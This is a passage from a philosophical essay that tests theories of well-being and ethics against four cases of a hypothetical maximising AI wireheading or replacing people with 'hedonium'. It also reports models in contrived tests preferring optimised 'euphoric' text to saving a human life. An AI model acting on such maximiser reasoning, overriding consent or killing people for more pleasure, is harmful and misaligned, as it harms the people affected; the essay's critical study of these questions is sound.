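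Knutsson notes that Shulman's comparison of pleasure and pain omits the cost and difficulty of producing the optimised hardware. The comparison with humans has the same omission, but it matters less the longer the hedonium lasts. Suppose wireheaded humanity yields 1 unit of pleasure a year, hedonium would yield 10, and the conversion takes a century in which nobody feels anything. The hedonium's total would catch up with humanity's about eleven years after the conversion ends. Construction costs could make keeping humanity the better option only if they were enormous or the hedonium would not last long.

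An AI that could use the whole Sun would nevertheless gain almost nothing from converting people, compared with converting everything else. Eight billion human bodies use less than a trillion watts, whereas the Sun gives out nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so the bodies' share is about two parts in a thousand trillion. Growing people's food takes much more energy than that, but the share is still very small. Premise 3 still requires converting people, because a strict maximiser cannot forgo even a tiny gain.

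### Did the electrodes produce pleasure?

Premise 4 assumes that engineers could produce pleasure on demand, but the most famous evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Olds originally thought that his rats pressed the lever because the current felt good. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle* recounts how later researchers traced this kind of reward-seeking to the dopamine system, and how scientists for a time regarded dopamine as a pleasure substance. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues then argued that "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward, had been conflated with "liking", the pleasure of getting it.

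To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works for something. They put a sweet solution into a rat's mouth, watch its face and body, and count rhythmic tongue movements as a sign of liking. According to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, human infants and other primates share many of these facial reactions to pleasant and unpleasant tastes.

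*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes experiments in which ordinary people took L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine in the brain, and did not rate their pleasure any higher. Dopamine surges tracked how much people wanted more of a drug, but only poorly tracked how much they liked it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that when researchers blocked people's dopamine receptors or lowered their dopamine through diet, the subjects wanted less of a food or drug but liked it as much as before.

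A rat that crosses an electrified grid to reach a lever may feel an overwhelming urge and little else. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, conclude that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may not have produced pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* describes the split between wanting and liking as abnormal, occurring mostly in addiction or when something artificially interferes with the dopamine system. An electrode is artificial interference, so a wirehead might want the stimulation without enjoying it.

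Heath's patients are harder to judge. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes his programme for institutionalised people with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other severe conditions. Heath called the results dramatic, but he was assessing his own treatment. A patient who keeps pressing a button may be enjoying the current, or may only feel that the next press will satisfy him.

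Wireheading may still be possible, because the early electrodes may have been in the wrong place. Berridge's group has since found "hedonic hotspots", small regions that can intensify liking when researchers stimulate them with drugs or light. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes them as painting pleasure onto sensations, which is the gloss Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind.

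Some evidence also comes from humans. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of reward such as money, and it dampened brain activity when the reward arrived but not while they waited for it. This is roughly what we would expect if opioids have more to do with liking than with anticipation.

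The closest thing to a real pleasure switch comes from epilepsy surgery. Some patients have seizures that begin with a feeling of ecstasy, and *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* reports that doctors reproduced the feeling by stimulating the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. In one case, the stimulation produced the feeling in a patient who had never had ecstatic symptoms. In another, stimulating a different part of the insula gave a patient a feeling "like an eternity", which the patient compared to a teenage experience with LSD and mushrooms. These are brief episodes in a handful of people, so they are weak evidence about decades of continuous bliss. It is also unclear whether the pleasure would fade, though *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* finds little evidence that addicts usually come to like their drug less, even as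 they want it more.

Current research therefore supports a modest version of the premise. Some stimulation of the human brain does seem to produce bliss, but nobody knows how to sustain it. An AI that measured pleasure by lever presses or dopamine could produce another outcome that nearly every theory can reject, a world full of people who crave brain stimulation but don't enjoy it. A hedonist would have no reason to defend that outcome, and would have a strong reason to prevent it if the craving were unpleasant. But an AI that understood the difference between craving and liking would aim at liking, and the four cases stipulate that the pleasure is real.

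### Could hedonium feel anything?

Hedonium raises a further doubt because it requires pleasure in something that isn't a human or an animal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper about language agents (AI systems that use a language model to plan and act), connects this to an old dispute about what pleasure is. Phenomenal theories define pleasure by how an experience feels, while attitudinal theories define it by the attitude someone takes towards the experience, such as wanting it for its own sake. The paper concludes that language agents probably have no pleasure or pain if phenomenal theories are correct. It may be easier for a machine to have pleasure if attitudinal theories are correct, and hedonium could then take few resources to make.

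Opinions vary widely on whether digital systems could feel pleasure. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes the view that pleasant or unpleasant experience is unlikely in artificial neural networks but very likely in emulations of whole brains and in hardware that works more like neurons. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview, the philosopher David Pearce argues that digital computers cannot feel pleasure, however complex their programs, because they cannot combine separate bits of information into one unified experience. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. If he is right, a universe of digital hedonium would be worthless to a hedonist, although hedonium grown from living tissue might still be possible.

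The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), an empirical project that shares the philosophical paper's title, shows how hard this would be to check. The researchers optimised texts and images, which they call "euphorics", so that language models would prefer them to alternatives. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The euphorics also raised the models' reports of their own wellbeing, which the researchers take as a sign that the measures have a common source. But they trained the euphorics only on the models' choices, and a choice is closer to a lever press than to a tongue movement. The researchers say today's systems are not necessarily conscious.

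Doubt about whether machines can feel lowers the expected value of hedonium, but hedonium may still rank above wireheaded humans. If it would yield a thousand times as much pleasure per joule as they do, assuming it can feel, then even a 1% chance that it feels anything makes its expected yield ten times theirs. A hedonist who maximises expected pleasure would prefer the humans only if she were more than 99.9% sure that hedonium feels nothing. She would also have good reasons to find out whether it feels anything before choosing.

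### Better pleasures

So far "pleasure" has meant roughly what Jeremy Bentham had in mind, a quantity that depends only on intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill, answering the charge that hedonism was a doctrine worthy only of swine, held that pleasures also differ in quality. He judged one pleasure more desirable than another if most people who had experienced both preferred it. A follower of Mill could say that most people who had experienced both would prefer friendship and poetry to the electrode.

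The vote might go the other way, though. The woman in the voluntary case tried the implant for a month, lived without it for a year and then asked for it back, so she is one of the few people qualified to vote. But she may want the implant more than she likes it. The year without it is supposed to guard against that, but repeated use of addictive drugs can leave the dopamine system over-reactive for a long time, and an implant might do the same.

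Mill's view also faces a more basic objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism, the standard criticism is that the quality of a pleasure either reduces to its quantity or depends on something a hedonist may not appeal to. If poetry is better than the electrode because it involves understanding, then understanding seems to be good too. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* discusses what it calls the "bolt-on view", on which every pleasant experience is pleasant because the same brain circuit, or set of circuits, is active alongside it. This would make Mill's distinction much harder for a hedonist to maintain. Current research leans towards the bolt-on view, and Berridge and Kringelbach describe surprisingly similar circuitry behind very different pleasures.

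Even if Mill is right, an AI that maximised higher pleasures would not leave people alone. It would build minds that intensely enjoy reading poetry, and if having them reread the best line forever took fewer resources than having them read the whole poem, it might do that instead. Mill's theory changes what hedonium would consist of, and may mean that making it takes more resources, but does not by itself protect people from being turned into it.

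The philosopher Fred Feldman offers hedonists a different way to value some pleasures more than others, based on what the pleasures are about. On his attitudinal view, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that one is pleased to be having, and people can also be pleased about states of affairs, such as a friend's recovery. On a truth-adjusted version, being pleased about something true is worth more than being pleased about something false. This version would count against Nozick's experience machine, whose user is delighted by achievements that never happened.

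A hedonist could discount pleasure that rests on a mistake, but I don't think this counts against the electrode. A wirehead who is simply pleased to be feeling what she feels is making no mistake, because she really is feeling it. Hedonium could also avoid the discount if each of its tiny minds took constant delight in the fact that two and two make four. A hedonist could instead discount undeserved pleasure, but it is hard to say what a mind deserves in the first second of its existence.

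Feldman's "altitude-adjusted" version handles wireheading better because it gives more value to pleasure in worthy objects, so bliss about nothing in particular might count for little. But its defenders have to say which objects are worthy, which is difficult without treating things like knowledge and love as important in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a similar concession, on which pleasure is necessary for value but sufficient only when further conditions hold. Such a theory avoids endorsing wireheading by giving up much of what made hedonism distinctive.

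### Happy lives and gradients of bliss

A hedonist might also hold that pleasure has value only as part of a life. People who look forward to a large population of happy digital minds usually picture beings with memories, plans and friends, rather than one moment on repeat. A hedonist who valued pleasure only when such a being felt it would see no value in a loop of the second in which someone hears "yes" to a marriage proposal.

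But she would have to explain why the life matters. If it matters because a mind can't feel pleasure without memory and plans, then her objection is a guess about consciousness, and she should drop it if the guess turns out wrong. If it matters even when the loop feels just as good, then pleasure isn't the only thing she values. Some hedonists would instead accept the loop, saying that we dislike repetition because it bores us, and that the mind in the loop is never bored because every moment is equally blissful.

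How much of a life she requires also matters a lot. If she requires only a little, the requirement would not rule out imposed wireheading, because a person with an electrode still has a past and a body. If she requires much more, it might rule that out, but it would still allow an AI to replace humanity with minds that lead full and happy lives using fewer resources than humans do.

Pearce's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* contrasts uniform bliss with "gradients of bliss", in which life still has ups and downs but even the worst moments feel better than the best do today. Someone with gradients can still tell good news from bad and act on the difference, which is impossible under constant stimulation because everything is equally rewarding. Pearce concludes that such stimulation is incompatible with intelligence. He also suggests that people find gradients attractive because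 a higher baseline of happiness seems to preserve a person's memories and values, and find hedonium chilling because turning a person into it seems to end her existence.

A real example in the interview is Jo Cameron, whose genes give her an unusually high baseline of happiness. Pearce wants researchers to study people like her for any pitfalls of being always happy, though to varying degrees. If a whole population could live as she does, an AI told to make people happy would have a much less alarming option than electrodes, though it would still need people's consent to change them.

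A classical utilitarian can't escape the argument by appealing to gradients of bliss, and Pearce doesn't claim that she can. He writes that she seems committed to converting all accessible matter and energy, including people and animals, into uniform bliss. Gradients are useful to her for now because someone has to stay intelligent enough to look after the universe. But a capable AI could do that job, and then she would no longer need intelligent minds that feel less than maximum bliss.

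Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering and uses happiness only to break ties. He says that this view, unlike classical utilitarianism, would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to create more bliss. But it has a well-known problem, since the quickest way to end suffering is to end life. He also wants humanity to change, and says in the interview that "archaic humans" should be "reprogrammed or retired".

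Pearce proposes a compromise similar to Bostrom's, in which hedonium would spread everywhere except in a region reserved for minds that live on gradients of bliss. He thinks most people wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon into hedonium. He may be right, but people might care more about a galaxy that their descendants could have settled.

### Would the best hedonium be intense?

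In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) argues that almost everyone who discusses hedonium may be wrong to imagine the most intense pleasure possible. If each extra unit of pleasure on a planet takes more resources than the last, robots maximizing total pleasure would spread out and create many mediocre experiences rather than push every planet to its limit.

A toy example shows why. Suppose it costs f units of resources to reach a new planet, and w² more to produce w units of pleasure there. The robots then want to maximise the pleasure they get per unit of resources, which is

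w ÷ (f + w²).

The pleasure produced per unit of resources is greatest when w, the pleasure produced on each planet, equals the square root of f, the resources needed to reach it. If reaching a planet takes 1 unit of resources, the robots should produce 1 unit of pleasure there, for a return of 0.5. Producing 100 units on each planet would lower the return to about 0.01. With a million units of resources, the robots could create 500,000 units of pleasure across 500,000 mediocre planets, but only about 10,000 units across a hundred blissful ones.

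The result changes when there isn't time to reach so many planets. If the robots could only reach a hundred, their best option would be to use 10,000 of their million units on each, which brings every planet close to 100 units of pleasure. Trammell likewise finds that a finite time horizon pushes the robots back towards more intense experiences, because expanding through space brings diminishing returns.

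If intense pleasure does take disproportionately more resources than mild pleasure, the mediocre planets are hedonium, since hedonium means whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of resources. The universe might be filled with mildly content minds instead of ecstatic ones. That may seem duller or less frightening, but it doesn't help human beings much. A mildly content mind still doesn't need a body, a family or a job, so the robots would have the same reason to replace people who do.

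### The verdicts on each case

A hedonist who wants to spare humanity can do it more directly by rejecting premise 3 and holding that nobody may kill people or operate on them without consent, even to produce more pleasure. In the table, "with constraints" refers to this view. The other versions below the first row all require people to maximise something, but differ over what.

| Version of hedonism | Voluntary wireheading | Imposed wireheading | Replacement | Unclaimed resources |
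|---|---|---|---|---|
| About well-being only | Good for her, if she gains pleasure | Good for each person who gains pleasure | Bad for people who lose future pleasure | The new minds fare well |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Right only if nothing else she could do yields more pleasure | Better than ordinary life, worse than replacement | Required, if nothing yields more | Better than leaving matter idle, worse than converting everything |
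| Maximising for existing people only | As above, counting existing people | Favoured | Strongly opposed | Indifferent |
| Mill's higher pleasures | Depends on people who know both | Opposed, if those people prefer ordinary pleasures | Favoured, if the new minds have higher pleasures | Favoured on the same condition |
| Truth-adjusted | Little or no discount | Little or no discount | Favoured, with minds pleased about truths | Favoured, with minds pleased about truths |
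| Pleasure only within a life | Depends how much of a life remains | Depends how much of a life remains | Opposed for loops, favoured for cheaper happy lives | Loops worthless, happy lives favoured |
| With constraints | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

The first row of the table doesn't say what anyone may do. In the other rows, the theories with a more refined account of pleasure mostly change which minds should replace us. The versions that rule out replacement either don't count the pleasure of new minds as a reason to kill people, or forbid the killing whatever its results. Both positions are compatible with the simplest views of pleasure, including Bentham's.

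Hedonistic utilitarianism also supports voluntary wireheading less than people usually assume. The woman in that case is healthy and has no dependants, so she could spend the next twenty years raising money to treat other people's chronic pain. If that would increase total well-being more than her own bliss would, the theory implies that she should leave the implant switched off and that the clinic should give her bed to someone else.

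## What the rival theories say about the four cases

At least two non-hedonist theories have versions that could accept imposed wireheading, and some would replace humanity with something other than hedonium. The case for a shared prohibition usually assumes that only hedonism rejects it. Muehlhauser and Helm did not check this assumption for most theories. They had no space to examine perfectionism, virtue theories, contractarian theories or Kantian ethics, and they leave readers to imagine a machine following each one.

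### Desires that an AI can rewrite

On a desire-satisfaction theory, whether the electrode is good or bad for a person depends on what she wants. The woman in the voluntary case understands the implant and still wants it after a year without it, so a desire theorist has little reason to object. Most people don't want an electrode, so imposed wireheading seems bad for them. Preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy as many desires as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones, would then forbid it.

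An essay on the website Reducing Suffering extends this into a general defence of preference utilitarianism. Critics of a moral theory often object that a machine following it strictly would do something nobody wants. The essay replies that a preference-utilitarian machine would avoid such an outcome because it aims to satisfy preferences.

This defence fails if the machine can change what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why an AI might satisfy more desires by changing what people want than by building them a utopia. People's preferences are often incoherent, and no world can satisfy an incoherent set. People also compete, so one person's success may be another's disappointment. An AI could remove both obstacles by making everyone want only to lie on the ground. People lying on the ground would then have everything they wanted. This would involve no illusion, so it would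 meet Muehlhauser and Helm's requirement that a satisfied desire must really come true.

A desire theorist can't simply forbid all changes to people's desires. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a teenager called Ann who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't change the world to fit her wish, so it seems right for them to interest her in painting or sport. Later Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains, her partner Ben wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. A friend might reasonably try to change what one of them wants, too.

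Zinke then describes a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she will desperately want it to be even. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, everyone ought to be plugged into the machine, and anyone who can plug others in ought to do so. This is close to imposed wireheading, except that nobody has to feel any pleasure.

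One might object that people also have preferences about their preferences, and that Ann doesn't want anyone tampering with hers. Zinke answers that the machine could change these higher-order preferences first. Once Ann no longer minds the tampering, it frustrates nothing she wants. A preference that also forbids changes to itself would be harder to overcome, but even then, satisfying all her other preferences might outweigh it.

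Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a man's present desires, including the desire to be left alone, have a total strength of 100, and all of them will be satisfied if the AI does nothing. An implant would frustrate them all but create a new desire to lie still, with a strength of 500, and satisfy that. If we add satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, leaving him alone scores 100 and the implant scores 400. If created desires count for nothing, the implant scores −100. If they count at a fraction d of their strength, the implant wins when

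−100 + 500d > 100,

which means whenever d is above 0.4. The AI could also make the new desire stronger. At a strength of 50,000, it wins if d is above 0.004, so no fixed discount protects the man from a sufficiently strong implant.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, used an addictive drug to make a similar point. Someone injects you with it, and every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will always have plenty. A "summative" theory, which adds up all of a person's desires as in the example above, implies that the injection made your life go better. According to Heathwood (2020), Parfit preferred a "global" version, which considers only desires about one's life as a whole or large parts of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so the global version avoids this result. But a summative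 theory could approve of a world full of people who crave brain stimulation without enjoying it, as long as they can always get it.

The global version doesn't help if the AI also rewrites people's desires about their whole lives. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a case of this kind, adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these attachments with others that bring him more satisfaction over his lifetime. John Rawls objected that theories in favour of such a pill treat us as "bare persons", ready to abandon any loyalty for a more satisfying life. The essay argues that if Arneson would rather keep Sam, the pill would be worse for him, however pleased he would be afterwards. If he never takes it, the desires that would have approved of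 it never exist, so refusing the pill doesn't neglect them.

The essay calls views of this kind "preference-affecting". On these views, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but neutral to create new preferences that are then satisfied. One worry is that this leaves out babies, who have few preferences yet, and people who aren't born. A version that counts every desire that will exist whatever we choose can answer much of this worry. On this version, a pregnant woman deciding whether to drink should consider what her child will want, because the child will want things either way, but she need not consider a desire that only an implant would create.

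Zinke suggests a similar principle: satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change them only if that is impossible. But Zinke doubts that preference utilitarianism can justify it. The natural justification, that people should shape their own preferences, treats autonomy as valuable apart from the satisfaction it brings. Voorhoeve also argues that people's concern about which preferences they have, and their ability to change them, undermine the case for treating welfare as preference satisfaction.

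The reply in favour of existing desires seems right to me about why desires matter. If we satisfy someone's desires for her sake, it is odd to do so by giving her different ones. But a utilitarian who only wants to maximise total satisfaction can't make this reply without changing the theory. So there are two desire theories, and they disagree about imposed wireheading.

Muehlhauser and Helm favour a third version, based on what people would want if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. This version rejects imposed wireheading unless people's better-informed selves would choose it. Most people seem unlikely to choose it, though nobody knows how far their values would converge under those conditions.

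The desire theories also disagree about replacement. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, so a theory that puts existing desires first condemns killing people to replace them. A summative theory could favour it if the AI replaced people with minds that each had one very strong desire and always got what they wanted. These minds would be hedonium only if they were also the most efficient way to produce pleasure. A summative theory would also favour creating them in the distant galaxies. If existing desires come first, it matters more whether anyone alive has plans for those galaxies.

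### Goods that the electrode leaves out

On an objective-list theory, the woman in the voluntary case can be mistaken about her own good, even with all the facts and a year to think. She is giving up friendship and knowledge, and wanting the implant strongly does not make up for losing them. If pleasure is also on the list, the implant might still be best for somebody whose only alternative was constant misery, but she is healthy.

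How an objective-list theorist values hedonium depends partly on how she combines the goods. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, gives a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. A future might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02 because of the one low score.

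Suppose hedonium scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for both knowledge and friendship. Someone who averages the three scores gives it a third of the maximum value, so they would see turning an empty galaxy into hedonium as an improvement. Someone who multiplies the scores gives it zero and would think the change makes no difference. Both would object if the galaxy could have held a flourishing civilisation instead.

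Both would reject imposed wireheading, because it takes the same goods away from everyone. They would also reject replacing people with hedonium. But if an AI could build minds that had deeper friendships and more knowledge than we do, and used fewer resources, a theorist who wanted the greatest total of these goods would want the AI to replace us with those minds. Her objection to hedonium is about what would replace us, so she needs a further principle to object to the killing.

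Perfectionism holds that a good life develops the capacities that are central to human nature, especially reason. Few lives, if any, would develop them less than one spent for decades under an electrode. Perfectionists therefore have a strong objection to the voluntary case, although they needn't think that anyone may stop the woman.

Virtue ethicists reach a similar judgement by asking what a person of good character would do. Aristotle observed that nobody would choose to live with a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. He also thought that pleasure completes an activity, so the worth of a pleasure depends on the activity. A virtue ethicist can thus call the woman's choice foolish or self-indulgent. Imposing the same life on everybody would be arrogant and unjust, and killing everybody would be worse.

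The distant galaxies are harder for virtue ethics. Filling them with happy minds might show generosity, since nobody there was happy before. It might also show vanity, if one generation used a hundred billion galaxies as a monument to its own idea of the good. Virtue ethics has no formula for weighing the generosity against the vanity, and ordinary experience of generous and vain people doesn't help much at that scale.

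### Duties, agreements and rights

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, discusses a comfortably-off man who would rather enjoy himself than develop his talent. Kant concedes that humanity could survive if everyone lived like this, and unfairly cites the South Sea Islanders as an example. But he argues that a rational being cannot will this way of living as a universal law, because such a being necessarily wants all his faculties developed.

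This is what Kant calls a wide duty, which leaves room for choice about how and when to fulfil it. It would allow a holiday, and perhaps the woman's month-long trial of the implant, but a permanent implant would leave her no later time to develop anything. Kant also discusses a man who wants to kill himself because he expects more trouble than enjoyment from living longer. Kant says that killing himself would violate a strict duty. If lasting bliss would end the woman's use of reason, a Kantian might say that she is likewise giving up her rational nature for the sake of how she feels. The comparison is imperfect, since she would stay alive and the clinic could switch the implant off.

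Kantian ethics may therefore condemn voluntary wireheading more firmly than any other theory here. But the duties it appeals to are duties to oneself, which Kant in his later work separates from the duties that other people may enforce. A Kantian could tell the woman her choice is wrong without thinking an AI should prevent it.

A Kantian would judge the other cases by Kant's claim that every rational being exists as an end in itself and never merely as a means. Replacement treats people merely as means almost literally, because the AI uses them as raw material. Imposed wireheading less obviously uses people, since the AI acts for their happiness, but a Kantian would still reject it because it overrides the reason with which they choose their own ends. Hedonium in empty galaxies uses nobody, and minds with no capacity for reason aren't ends in themselves in Kant's sense. A Kantian might consider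 the project pointless, but it's hard to say what duty it would breach.

Contractualists ask what principles people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Nearly anyone could reject a principle that let an AI operate on her brain without asking. Someone who would love the implant may want the AI to be free to install it, but she can ask for one. A rule that requires consent burdens her very little and protects everyone else, so her objection is weak.

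Someone who would be blissful with an implant but will never ask for one has a slightly better complaint. If hedonism about well-being is true, she misses a great good because nobody forces the implant on her. But she could have had it, and it's difficult to see how she could reasonably insist that others override her refusal.

Replacement is an easier case for Scanlon's theory. The people killed have as strong an objection as anyone can have, and minds that the AI never creates can't object. Scanlon also compares objections one person at a time, so trillions of small gains don't add up to outweigh a death. In the case of the unclaimed galaxies, only people who hoped to settle there have an obvious objection.

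Rights theories start from a related criticism of utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Rawls and Nozick both objected that utilitarianism treats separate people like parts of a single person. I may accept an hour at the dentist to spare myself a month of toothache, but that doesn't show that you should suffer to spare me the toothache. Nozick concluded that nothing can justify sacrificing some people for others. The entry notes that a utilitarian could reply that it is always rational to reduce total harm, and that my visit to the dentist is an example involving only one person.

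Even if Nozick is right, his argument applies better to replacement than to imposed wireheading. In replacement, existing people lose everything and new minds get the benefit, whereas in imposed wireheading each person receives the bliss that is supposed to compensate her. If hedonism about well-being is true, imposed wireheading sacrifices nobody for anybody else.

To condemn wireheading, a rights theorist must appeal to people's right not to be interfered with, even for their own good. On Nozick's view, I have a right not to be punched on the nose, but I can waive it by agreeing to a boxing match. The woman in the voluntary case has waived her right against the surgeon in much the same way, but in the imposed case nobody has waived any right. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick's main work on rights, also treats the right not to be killed without provocation as a central example, so his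 view condemns replacement.

Some liberals reach a similar result about the law without accepting all of Nozick's theory. As *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains, Feinberg held that only wrongful harm or offence to others is a good reason for a criminal law, and that consent normally removes the wrong. On that view, a state has no good reason to make the woman's implant a crime, even if it ruins her life.

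Consent protects people only if the AI can't manufacture it. An AI that can rewrite desires could make everyone want an implant and then ask their permission. A rights theorist would have to say that this permission is worthless because the AI had already violated people's rights by rewriting their desires. That seems correct, but the rule then has to cover persuasion and drugs as well as surgery, and it may be hard to distinguish persuading someone from tampering with her.

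*Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* points out that justice, for Nozick, covers only duties owed to individuals. A duty never to eat bananas, even if everyone agreed to eat one and would benefit, would not be a duty of justice because it would be owed to no one. If nobody has a claim to a distant galaxy, a duty not to waste it on hedonium looks similar, so it may not be a duty of justice either.

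People might have a claim to a share of the galaxies. John Locke thought that anyone who takes something from the common stock should leave "enough, and as good" for others. An AI that takes every galaxy within reach fails to do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that any division of space would satisfy everyone. If the first to arrive can keep what they find, a few people may end up owning nearly everything, and if everyone gets an equal share, some may squander theirs or use it to do harm. A rights theorist can accept hedonium in a galaxy that its owner acquired fairly, but there is no agreed account of how anyone could fairly acquire a galaxy.

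### People who already exist, and people in pain

Jan Narveson described what philosophers call a person-affecting view, one that is "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Like the hedonist who cares only about existing people, person-affecting views can condemn replacement, because the new minds' happiness doesn't make up for the deaths. But *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* warns that not every person-affecting view rules out killing and replacing people. A mixed view that also gives some weight to new happiness would allow replacement if the gain were large enough, and hedonium is designed to make the gain as large as possible.

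Person-affecting views imply little about hedonium in the unclaimed galaxies, because it is neither good nor bad for anyone who would otherwise exist. These views specify only whose well-being counts, so they favour imposed wireheading if combined with hedonism and oppose it if combined with a theory that respects existing desires.

Suffering-focused views include negative utilitarianism, which in its strictest form counts only suffering. If the implants work, imposed wireheading ends all human suffering at once, so on this view it is a huge improvement on the present. People might be terrified if they knew what was coming, but an AI could avoid that by acting while they slept. Like the summative desire theory, strict negative utilitarianism could therefore accept imposed wireheading, even though it places no value on the pleasure.

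Strict negative utilitarianism would also permit replacement if the killing were painless and hedonium felt no pain, because it allows ending life to end suffering.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on some suffering-focused views, widespread settlement of other star systems would be a catastrophe however people divided them up, and it might be best to leave most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve. Painless hedonium would be harmless by this standard, but the scale makes mistakes dangerous. If an AI made 10³¹ minds and one in a trillion was accidentally in agony, that would be 10¹⁹ minds, more than a billion for every human alive today. Someone who cared only about suffering would therefore have good reason to leave the galaxies empty.

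Milder views have different implications. After allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill himself estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. At that weight, hedonium with very few accidents could still be very good. To condemn imposed wireheading, someone with this view would have to appeal to consent or the goods people lose, as in the theories above.

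### Why agreement about health and wealth may not last

People who hold these theories agree about a lot in practice. Hardly any of them would oppose a cheap cure for malaria. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, concludes that such agreement on health, wealth and autonomy is weak evidence that people already share most of their values, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant, and a desire theorist because illness makes it harder for people to get what they want, so neither has to think that health is good in itself.

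Suppose that, on every theory, the best use of the first 10 units of resources is curing disease. After that, the hedonist wants to spend everything on bliss, the objective-list theorist on friendship and discovery, and the summative desire theorist on minds that are easy to satisfy. Without any change in their views, they agree on how to spend all of a 10-unit budget but only 1% of a 1,000-unit budget.

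MacAskill and Moorhouse use "happiness machines" to show how much the theories could disagree. These machines are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist could think that a universe full of them had lost nearly everything of value, and a hedonist could think the same of a universe full of achievement, learning and love. Nobody can build either universe at present, so the disagreement barely affects how anyone should spend money on fighting malaria.

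They also offer a reason why the theories agree so well on familiar cases. Philosophers test theories of well-being against their intuitions about ordinary lives and drop those that fit badly. The remaining theories are like different curves drawn through the same few points, close together near those points but possibly far apart elsewhere. Wireheading is very different from the ordinary lives used to test the theories, so they may disagree widely about it.

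This argument is about the best outcomes, whereas a prohibition only needs agreement about bad ones. It gives no reason to expect that theories will start to disagree about dolorium. But it does make each theory more likely to regard the others' ideal futures as losing most of the achievable value, and when that happens, a near-unanimous rule can forbid everything.

The argument also mainly concerns theories that assign value to outcomes and favor producing more of it. A rule against operating on people without their consent doesn't change as technology improves. As an AI becomes able to do more with a galaxy, the hedonist and the objective-list theorist disagree more about how to use it, but the Kantian and the rights theorist still object to forced surgery. Agreement about what an AI may do to people could therefore last longer than agreement about what it should build.

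### Pleasure, coercion and killing

The table gives the usual verdicts. "Accepts" means that the theory has no decisive objection, which is weaker than recommending the case.

| Theory | Voluntary wireheading | Imposed wireheading | Replacement | Unclaimed resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire theory, existing desires first | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Depends what people want done there |
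| Desire theory, summative | Accepts, if the total rises | May favour, if it also rewrites desires | May favour, for minds with easily met desires | Favours minds with easily met desires |
| Objective-list and perfectionist, maximising | Bad for her | Rejects | Rejects hedonium, may favour richer minds | Wasteful if richer lives are possible |
| Kantian ethics | Probably wrong, but not for others to prevent | Rejects | Rejects | No clear objection |
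| Contractualism | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts, unless someone has a claim |
| Virtue ethics | Foolish | Rejects | Rejects | Unclear |
| Rights-based liberalism | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts, if the owner's claim is fair |
| Person-affecting views | Depends on the theory of well-being | Depends on the theory of well-being | Rejects, in many versions | Neutral |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, if painless | Accepts if painless, but fears accidents |

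More of the theories reject replacement than any other case, and nearly as many reject imposed wireheading. The main exceptions are theories that add up a single quantity, either satisfied desire or suffering avoided, and so permit any method that improves the total. The rows shouldn't be counted equally, because people give some of these theories much more credence than others, and a person-affecting view can be combined with several of them.

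Rejection is much weaker in the other two cases. Objective-list theorists, perfectionists, Kantians and virtue ethicists can all criticise the woman who chooses the implant without holding that anybody should stop her. In the case of the unclaimed galaxies, the most common objection is that there are better things to do with them, but this objection doesn't apply if the alternative is to leave them empty for ever.

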